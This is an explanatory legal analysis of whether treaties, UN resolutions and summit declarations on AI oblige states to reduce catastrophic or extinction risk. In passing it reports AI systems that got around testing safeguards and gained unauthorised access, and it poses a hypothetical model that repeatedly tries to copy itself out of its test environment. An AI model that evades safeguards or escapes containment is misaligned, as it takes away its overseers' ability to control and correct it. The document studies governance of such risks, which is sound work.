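# Whether existing international AI instruments address catastrophic and extinction risk

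## What makes an international text binding, and what would count as addressing extinction risk

Since 2023, governments have agreed on several international texts about artificial intelligence (AI), including a summit declaration, resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly and one treaty. Commentators disagree about whether any of these texts obliges anyone to reduce the risk that AI kills a very large number of people, or everyone. They disagree partly about the wording and partly about the more basic question of which kinds of text can oblige a state to do anything.

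In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the most capable AI models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration is not a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024, but its stated subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (below, "the Convention"). Anyone who argues that states have already dealt with the danger has to show either that the declaration is effective without being a treaty or that the Convention addresses catastrophic harm even though that is not its stated subject.

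### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death, that falls short of extinction. The difference matters in law because survivors of a catastrophe can still investigate, pay compensation and amend the rules, while extinction would leave nobody to do so. To address extinction risk, a rule therefore has to change what people do beforehand, and one that works only by holding someone responsible afterwards does very little.

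Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but experts differ on what qualifies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", whether people gave control away or AI systems undermined it. An extremely costly recovery along a known path would meet the first definition but perhaps not the second, and parties to a treaty tend to argue over such differences.

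Loss of control is also a possible cause of disaster rather than the disaster itself. A footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe; it might leave humanity alive but marginalised indefinitely. Disaster can also happen without loss of control. People in full control of an AI system could use it to design a pathogen, and a treaty that dealt only with loss of control would not cover this.

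In September 2026, 22 political leaders, mostly presidents and prime ministers, signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The same month, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Others reject the warnings. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US defence department dismissed one that several AI researchers had backed.

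The legal question can be answered without settling that argument, because states can make or fail to make binding rules against a danger regardless of how likely they consider it.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty in Article 2 as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A text's title therefore doesn't determine whether it is binding. A "declaration" can be binding if states intend it to create legal duties, but they sometimes choose that word because they don't intend to create any.

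A large treaty usually comes to bind a state in stages.

A signature alone binds a state to a treaty only if the treaty provides for that or the states otherwise agreed to it. Articles 11 to 16 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, published by the UK foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), list the other ways a state can consent, of which ratification is the usual one. A state that has signed but not ratified has a weaker duty under Article 18. It must not act in ways that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court.

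Article 18 requires a signatory only to refrain from certain acts. If a treaty required safety tests, a state that had signed but not ratified it would not have to run any. The United States is in this position with the Convention, which it signed on 5 September 2024 but has not ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

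**Ratification** is the act by which a state establishes, towards other states, its consent to be bound by a treaty. Governments commonly need their legislature's approval first, which can take a while. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, but the Senate did not approve it until December 1974, by a unanimous vote. President Ford signed the instrument of ratification in January 1975.

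Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force as its own text provides, typically once a set number of states have ratified it. Until then, a state that has ratified is a "contracting State" and not yet a "party". Entry into force can take years. A UN conference adopted the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980.

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law to justify a failure to do so. A binding obligation is a duty under international law whose breach makes the state legally responsible to others. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. An AI treaty among countries with no frontier developers, however well designed, would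 therefore not bind the countries where those developers are based.

Under Article 31, interpreters of a binding treaty must give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The preamble is part of that context, so serious language there can help to settle what a later article means, though it does not normally impose a duty of its own. Under Article 32, interpreters can use the drafting record to confirm a reading, or to settle one where the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. General words can cover a danger the drafters did not name, such as extinction risk, but interpreters may not turn a treaty about one subject into a treaty about another because the second is more important.

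### What a text can do without binding

Lawyers call the remaining texts, such as declarations and resolutions, soft law. The commitments they state can matter even though the texts do not create legal duties by themselves.

General Assembly resolutions addressed to states are generally recommendations. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024. SecurityWeek's report, *UN Adopts Resolution Backing Efforts to Ensure Artificial Intelligence is Safe*, described such resolutions as not legally binding but "a barometer of world opinion". A summit declaration creates political expectations, so a government that ignores one may face embarrassment and awkward questions at the next summit, but no other state has a legal claim against it. Declarations can also start practical work. World leaders at the Bletchley summit mandated the *International AI Safety Report*,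 whose second edition drew on over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

An expert report is even further from law. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and they state in a disclaimer that their report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A state does not consent to anything by nominating an adviser. But such a report can make it harder for a government to claim later that it had no warning.

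Soft law can also serve as evidence of customary international law, and lawyers argue about this effect more than any other. Customary law consists of unwritten rules and can bind states that never signed anything. A customary rule exists only if states actually follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Resolutions can be evidence of that belief.

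The leading authority is the advisory opinion on nuclear weapons by the International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's principal court. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of these weapons. Some states argued that the Assembly had declared their use illegal in repeated resolutions since 1961, and that this proved a customary ban.

Assembly resolutions "may sometimes have normative value", the judges wrote, and a series of them may show a new rule gradually taking shape. This depends on the resolutions' content, the conditions in which the Assembly adopted them, and whether states regard them as stating a legal norm. Several of the resolutions on nuclear weapons had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, so the judges found that the series was a clear sign of "deep concern" but did not establish a legal rule.

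They also noted that the Assembly's 1961 resolution applied the general laws of war to nuclear weapons, which it would not have needed to do if a specific ban had already existed. Nobody had used the weapons in war for 50 years, but states were "profoundly divided" on whether that reflected a legal duty. The nuclear powers attributed it to luck and deterrence.

Anyone hoping to find an unwritten duty about AI and extinction should read the opinion closely, because the judges did not underrate the danger. They accepted that nuclear weapons have "the potential to destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". They still found no customary rule that specifically banned the weapons. They treated the existing treaties on making, possessing and testing them in the same way: these could be seen as "foreshadowing" a general ban on use, but they were not one. The size of a danger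 does not supply a missing rule. (The judges did go on to hold that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, though they could not decide about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. So general law that is older than a technology can sometimes catch it.)

Soft law can also become treaty law, and outer space is the standard example. In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for the exploration and use of space. Under these principles, no nation may claim sovereignty over space or celestial bodies, and states are responsible for their national activities there, including those of private bodies, which they must authorise and supervise. The declaration was not binding as a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October, included these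 principles in much the same words.

The United States and the Soviet Union, the only two countries then launching people into orbit, supported both texts. Comparison with the nuclear resolutions suggests that soft law has a chance of becoming binding when the states it would restrain are among those voting for it. Even then, states had to negotiate, sign and ratify a second document to turn the declaration into a treaty.

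### Four tests

Asking whether a text "addresses" extinction risk involves four separate tests, and a text can do well on one and badly on another.

1. **Does the text bind?** It has to be a treaty in force, or to state a rule of customary law, and the answer can differ from one state to the next.
2. **Does its scope reach frontier developers?** Treaties bind states, while mostly companies build frontier AI. A text passes if it makes the relevant states control what those companies do, without an exemption large enough to let the riskiest work through.
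3. **Do its words cover extinction?** The text need not contain the word. It is enough if the ordinary meaning takes in the death of everyone, either as a harm to prevent or because the text rules out the thing that would cause it.
4. **Does it require conduct that outsiders can check?** This has two halves: a specific act that a state must perform or avoid, and some means by which others can find out whether it has.

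"Catastrophic" is a borderline word on the third test. In everyday speech it covers the death of everyone, but drafters who wanted to name extinction could have written "extinction". Months before Bletchley, experts and public figures had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

The four tests measure only legal obligation, so a treaty could pass all of them with a safety standard too low to change anything.

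The Biological Weapons Convention is a useful test case because it concerns a technology that, like AI, could kill on an enormous scale. The parties undertake in Article I "never under any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons", according to the summary in *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 26 March 1975 and is legally binding on its 189 parties. Four more states have signed but not ratified it, so they owe only the weaker duty not to defeat its object and purpose. A party remains bound unless it withdraws, which it may do if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

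For the second test, the counterpart of a frontier developer is anyone able to make such a weapon. Article I applies only to states, but Article IV requires each state to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the same activities anywhere within its territory, jurisdiction or control. This covers company and university laboratories.

Article I passes the third test even though it does not mention extinction. It bans every biological weapon, whatever its likely death toll, so it covers a pathogen that could kill everyone. This is arguably better drafting than a ban on extinction-level weapons would be, since nobody has to prove how many people a weapon would kill before the ban applies.

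The treaty partly meets the fourth test. The prohibited conduct is specific enough, because a state either develops such weapons or does not. Judging compliance can still be difficult, since the treaty permits biological agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, and much of the same equipment can be used to make vaccines or weapons. The treaty also has no verification system. Under Article V, the parties consult one another about problems. Under Article VI, a party may ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

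States tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to an encyclopedia article, *Biological Weapons Convention*, negotiators drafted a protocol that would have set up an international organisation, with inspectors to visit declared facilities and investigate suspicious ones. In early 2001 they were still far apart on many points, including export controls and the scope of the visits. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the negotiations collapsed.

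The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for years after it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official papers. Other governments were suspicious, but the treaty provided no inspectors they could send. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a standing inspectorate, so it would fully pass the fourth test.

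## The Council of Europe convention: a binding treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI treaty, the Convention, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Union and 11 states outside the Council, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped draft it. It had not entered into force by December 2026, so its obligations are not yet binding.

The Explanatory Report, which the Council of Europe (2024) published alongside the treaty, contains the drafters' comments on each article. It carries less weight than the treaty because, according to its opening lines, it is not an authoritative interpretation of the provisions. The passage that comes closest to addressing loss of control appears only in this report, so it also carries less weight than the treaty's text.

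### Purpose

Under Article 1, the Convention aims to make activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from design through model building and testing to retirement, so in principle the Convention can apply to a model before anyone uses it.

Article 1 requires each party to "adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures to give effect to the Convention. Where necessary, the party must grade these measures by the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A small chance of an enormous harm could therefore justify strict measures. But the article sets no threshold or formula, and the Explanatory Report leaves each party to balance the competing interests. The word "maintain" also allows a state to conclude that its existing laws are enough.

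According to its drafters, the Convention does not regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such" and creates no new human rights obligations. It is meant to make states apply their existing obligations to AI.

### Four limits on the scope

Article 3 contains four limits, and each of them could matter for frontier AI.

A party must apply the whole Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the substantive duties, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

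The two options can lead to very different commitments, as the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database show. The EU will use its 2024 AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. That list does not include training a model, though a company that trains one normally intends to sell or use it. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any. According to the Explanatory Report, such measures need not include new legislation and can be voluntary, so an agreement with industry might be enough.

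In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group argued that the treaty is not especially binding because it is opt-in. That goes a little too far, since a party that did nothing about private companies would be in breach. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, argues more narrowly that unclear rules are a serious weakness when companies do so much of the work on AI.

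A party also need not apply the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whoever carries them out. Opinio Juris describes this as a "blanket exemption", but the activities must still comply with international law, and a dual-use system stays within the Convention insofar as its intended uses are unrelated to national security. However, the Convention names no outside body to decide whether a state has applied the exemption honestly, and governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a security matter.

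The Convention excludes national defence entirely. This exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. A military AI system able to cause mass death would therefore fall under other international law, but not under this treaty.

Finally, the Convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer makes the system available, its design and development should in principle comply too. The research exemption works well enough for a biased hiring tool, which does no damage until an employer uses it, but badly for a model that might escape during development.

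### Principles and risk management

Articles 7 to 13 set out principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Articles 8 and 12 come closest to addressing the control of dangerous systems. Article 8 requires measures to ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risks. Under Article 12, parties take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, which the drafters linked to making systems "secure and safe by design". Article 13 is weaker still, since it only calls on parties to enable controlled environments for developing and testing AI under official supervision.

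The passage closest to addressing loss of control is in the Explanatory Report's commentary on Article 15, which protects people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. The Explanatory Report says that human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its operator. This would be a real control requirement if it were in a treaty article, but here it is guidance on procedural safeguards, and the example given is a system that makes or informs decisions affecting human rights.

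Article 16 is the most important article for catastrophic risk. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose, considering their actual and potential impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must

- take account of how severe and how probable the impacts are,
- continue throughout the system's lifecycle,
- include monitoring and written records of the risks, and
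- require testing before first use and after significant changes, "where appropriate".

The Explanatory Report adds that duration and reversibility are very important too, and that testing may include giving independent auditors access.

Article 16 also contains the Convention's only reference to stopping AI activities. It requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that makes an honest assessment complies even if it decides against a ban. A state would also have to interpret "uses" unusually broadly to cover training a model that nobody has used yet.

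### Reports and oversight, but no inspectors

Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors (Article 24). The Conference is made up of state representatives and has no fixed meeting schedule. It can discuss problems and make recommendations but cannot issue binding orders (Article 23).

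Under Article 25, parties exchange information "as appropriate" about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one domestic mechanism with the independence, powers and expertise to oversee compliance. The drafters allowed this mechanism to be part of a government body. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the Convention means must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. Neither can take the other to a court without its agreement.

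Outsiders could therefore check whether a state had filed its report and set up an oversight body, but they would find it much harder to check whether its measures had reduced any risk. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty provides no international inspectors.

### Does a duty about human rights cover extinction?

The Convention never mentions extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. The argument that it still covers them starts from the right to life. The Convention's preamble refers to the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which both protect that right, and people must be alive to exercise any other right. A risk of human extinction is therefore a risk to human rights in the ordinary meaning of the words.

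The drafting record offers some support for reading the Convention to cover extinction risk. Under Article 16, parties should weigh how severe and how reversible potential impacts are, and extinction would be the most severe and least reversible. The drafters wanted the Convention to cover future risks as well as current ones, and they listed the Bletchley Declaration, with its warning of catastrophic harm, among the texts that inspired the negotiations.

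However, the preamble separates the "specific challenges" the Convention is meant to address from the "wider risks" it only encourages states to consider. Its examples of wider risks include those to human health, the environment and employment. If harm to human health belongs in that group, mass death may too. The Explanatory Report's examples of AI use are also far from extinction: welfare benefits, credit, recruitment, border control, policing and targeted advertising. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a death can both harm health and violate the right to life, and the examples are not offered as a complete list.

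Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, credit the Convention with being the first binding treaty on AI risks but object that "it fails to specifically address AI's potential existential risk". They are right that the text does not specifically address it. They also cite the drafters' remark about writing the principles "at a high level of generality", but that remark concerns only Articles 7 to 13. Article 16 is more detailed, but its weakness is that it leaves the regulatory choices to each party, which the drafters assumed was "best placed" to make them.

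Druzin and colleagues also argue that the right to life already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If they are right, the Convention matters more than their criticism suggests, because Article 4 requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations. Subject to the limits in Article 3, those obligations would include the duty to reduce extinction risk, although that duty would still come from older law.

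The Convention most plausibly covers extinction risk but requires parties to do very little about it. A party would probably breach Article 16 if it had credible evidence of the danger and took no measures at all. Studying the danger and accepting voluntary commitments from its companies would probably be enough to comply, particularly if the party had made Ukraine's choice on the private sector.

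### A model that might escape

Suppose the Convention is in force and a company in a party state has trained a new model. In the company's own tests, the model repeatedly tries to copy itself out of its test environment. The company has no government contract and has not released the model.

The state first has to decide whether the Convention applies. The model is unreleased, so the research exemption covers it unless the testing could interfere with human rights. If the company gave the model internet access and working passwords, the testing very likely falls outside the exemption and the Convention applies. If the tests ran on an isolated machine, the company will say that they threatened nobody. The state could reasonably answer that no test of a model able to escape is safely isolated, but no court or treaty body has ruled on that argument. It is also unclear whether the exemption still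 applies if the company's engineers already use the model for their daily work, because the Convention does not define "made available for use".

If the Convention applies, the state must address the risk. A state that has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to companies would need measures under Article 16 that require someone to assess the danger, act to prevent or reduce it, and record it. The state would also have to require testing before release, where appropriate. A state that has chosen "other appropriate measures" would still have to act, but could try guidance or a voluntary agreement first.

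In neither case does the Convention require the state to

- make the company report the test results to the government straight away,
- set a standard of containment that the company must meet,
- halt further training, or
- order the company to delete the model or shut it down.

A state may decide that none of these things is appropriate, or it may do all of them, since Article 22 allows parties to give wider protection than the Convention requires.

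Even if the research exemption applies, Article 3 preserves one duty, the exchange of information under Article 25, which expressly includes risks arising in research and in the private sector. A state that learned of the test results would therefore have to share relevant information with the other parties, "as appropriate". This duty is arguably the most useful part of the Convention in this case, but it depends on the company having told the government, and a state could still decide that sharing the results was inappropriate. If the state treated the project as a matter of national security, it would not have to apply even this duty.

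### Who has joined

Sources conflict on whether the Convention is in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reported that the Convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified.

This was a mistake. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only one ratification, by the EU, and no date of entry into force. It showed that the United Kingdom and Norway had signed but not ratified, and did not list France separately. The Council of Europe's own announcements fit this record. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, more than six months after the treaty had supposedly taken effect. When Albania signed on 15 June, the Council of Europe (2026) put the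 number of signatories at 21.

Under Article 30, the Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. To be in force by December 2026, it needed its fifth ratification by the end of August, but in October it had only one, from the EU. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

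The United States could be one of them, but it has only signed the convention, in September 2024. If it ratified, it could choose the looser option for private companies, and Article 35 would let it leave on roughly three months' notice without giving a reason.

China has not signed the Convention and at present cannot, because only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that took part in the drafting may sign, and China did not take part. Under Article 31, China could join once the Convention is in force, but only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

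## The non-binding texts: Bletchley, the United Nations and the declarations of 2026

So far the Convention binds neither China nor the United States, the two states that matter most for frontier AI, but both have accepted non-binding texts. They agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and let the UN General Assembly adopt its first resolution on AI without a vote in 2024.

All of these texts fail the first test, because none is a treaty and a few declarations over three years are very little evidence of customary law. They differ a good deal on the other three tests, mostly because of their scope and the verbs they use.

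### Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration does well on scope. It focuses mainly on frontier AI and on narrower systems that could be as harmful, and it has no exemption for military or national security work. It is borderline on the third test, because the strongest word it uses for harm is "catastrophic".

The British hosts had proposed blunter wording. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted a leaked draft from about two weeks before the summit. Several phrases changed before the UK government published the final text.

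| Subject | Draft of 16 October 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| How control might fail | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Importance of misuse and control problems | "the most significant of these risks" | "substantial risks may arise" |
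| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

The change in the second row matters most because the draft described AI systems that try to gain influence at people's expense, while the final text could describe an ordinary engineering fault. Not every edit weakened the text. One changed "significant, even catastrophic" harm to "serious, even catastrophic" harm. The negotiators seem to have agreed more easily on how bad the harm could be than on whether AI systems might pursue it themselves.

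The Bletchley Declaration uses weak verbs throughout. On frontier risks, the countries "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Each government judges what action is appropriate and could decide that none is. The countries "affirm" that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and "encourage" them to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities. They also recognise that their national policies may differ.

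An outsider could check whether the countries met again in 2024, as they said they looked forward to doing, and whether they supported the safety research network as promised. A country could do both without imposing any safety rules on developers.

### The Call for Control

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published by 22 political leaders on 21 September 2026, describes the danger in milder language than the Bletchley text. It refers to "serious risks to safety and security" and does not mention catastrophe. But its statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" is firmer than anything in the Bletchley text. Although "must" is a verb used in treaties, the sentence does not specify who has to keep AI under control, or how.

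The leaders made three requests:

1. They asked companies to develop safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. This is a slightly odd thing to ask of companies, since only a government can make testing mandatory.
2. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
3. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

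The third request goes furthest because it concerns an institution with the power to verify, which both the Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention lack. However, the leaders asked states only to explore the idea, which a state could do in one meeting.

The list of signatories published by the President of Finland includes 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa are among the countries listed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The UK did not sign even though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement.

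### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, a different group of governments signed a longer text in Paris, this time together with companies. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada calls it the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

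Press counts of the signatories differ. The Dutch government lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). France, Japan and the UK were gains, since they had not signed the Call for Control. But the United States and China again did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

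In the Paris Declaration, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a particular focus on dangerous misuse and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The declaration does not mention extinction or catastrophe. Its nearest phrase is "large-scale damages", in a passage about who should be accountable after such damages occur.

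The developers who signed also promise a fail-safe way to halt any model operations "within their control", even while a model is still in training or only their own staff use it. This covers more than the Convention, whose research exemption might exclude unreleased models. The promise is also specific enough to check, since an evaluator could ask a company to show that it can stop a training run.

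The words "within their control" weaken the commitment where it matters most. A developer does not control the operations of a model that has copied itself to someone else's servers, or of an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The developers also did not say when they would use the shutdown mechanism, so a company could build one and never have to use it.

Other commitments have similar gaps. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised, so companies in a country without such standards have nothing to comply with. Developers will support independent evaluation, but the same sentence qualifies this twice, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate". The signatories only recognise the value of sharing timely information about failures of control,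 and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments do make one fairly firm promise, to offer confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without retaliation.

None of these commitments has a deadline. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. That is a fair criticism of its enforcement, but the text is still the most specific of those covered here that governments and frontier developers have signed together.

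### Resolution 78/265

The resolution of March 2024 has far wider support and much less to do with extreme risk. As its title suggests, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024) is mostly about sustainable development. In the first two numbered paragraphs, the Assembly resolves to narrow the digital divide between and within countries, and to promote trustworthy AI to speed up progress on the UN's development goals.

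The United States led the resolution, and more than 120 other states co-sponsored it, according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, its official record shows.

The resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain". This limit is easy to miss, because it is inside a definition in the preamble.

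The words "catastrophe", "extinction" and "loss of control" do not appear in the resolution. The preamble lists many harms that badly designed or misused AI could cause, such as entrenching bias, spreading false information, violating privacy and holding back development. The item closest to mass harm is an increase in "the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". The resolution mentions human oversight once, mainly as a way to review automated decisions that affect people.

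The US representative did refer to "existential" challenges when introducing the text. The example that followed was deepfakes undermining political debate, so the word probably did not mean human extinction.

The strongest clause is in paragraph 5, where the Assembly calls on every state, and on other stakeholders where relevant, to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". This is the only call in any of these texts to stop using an AI system.

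On its ordinary meaning, the clause could cover a system that might kill everyone, because such a system poses an undue risk to the right to life. The Convention could cover it by the same reasoning. But the clause concerns only use, so, like the Convention's provision on moratoriums and bans, it would hardly apply to a model still in training. Nobody is responsible for deciding which risks are undue, and the wording "calls upon" makes the clause only a request.

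The provision on testing is weaker. In paragraph 6 the Assembly encourages states to promote safe AI by, among other things, "encouraging effective measures" to test systems and reduce risks before deployment. The resolution was adopted without a vote, so it avoids one problem that the International Court of Justice found with the nuclear resolutions, which had drawn many votes against. But with language like this, it would be hard to argue that states thought they were stating a legal norm.

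### *Governing AI for Humanity*

The UN's best-known report on AI governance, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), has even less legal standing than the resolution. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published it that September. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General convened the body for 12 months from October 2023, and its 39 members, from 33 countries, served in a personal capacity.

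No government signed or voted for the report. The members described it as a majority consensus and did not expect one another to endorse every point. An appointed group like this can advise states, but neither it nor the Secretary-General who appointed it can create duties for them.

The members made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments and others
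- an exchange for AI technical standards
- a network to build up AI skills and access to computing
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for governing training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

None of the seven would limit what a frontier developer may build.

Extinction comes up only as the most extreme opinion members heard in their consultations, with a footnote to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They wrote, "We do not know whether the utopian or dystopian future is more likely", and chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks.

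A poll they commissioned in May 2024 may help explain this. It asked 348 AI experts from 68 countries how worried they were that various harms would become substantially worse in the next 18 months. Of these experts, 78% were concerned about damage to the reliability of information and 75% about military use of AI by states, but fewer than half about unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control. The poll is poor evidence about long-term danger, though, because it asked only about the period up to November 2025.

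The advisory body had a mandate to consider an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one for the time being. Its members concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

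They doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a good model. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of what is needed to produce it, whereas AI has a very wide range of uses and its most powerful capabilities are spread across companies and states.

But they did not rule an agency out. They suggested developments that could justify one, such as "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed", systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They also warned that, because AI is so fast and opaque, waiting to respond until a threat emerges may be too late. This warning is difficult to reconcile with putting off an agency until such developments appear. The members' solution was to have experts monitor for them, and they suggested giving part of that job to the new scientific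 panel.

### The panel and the Global Dialogue

States acted fairly quickly on the first two recommendations. Fudan University reports that they wrote both into the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, in September 2024. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

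Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can regulate anyone. The Dialogue lets governments discuss their approaches. *AI explained*, from UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe, gave 6 July 2026 as the date of its first meeting, in Geneva. The panel publishes assessments that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and, like resolution 78/265, covers only non-military AI.

The panel has nevertheless been much more direct about extreme risk than the Assembly that created it. In its preliminary report, released on 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) reports that the panel found no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

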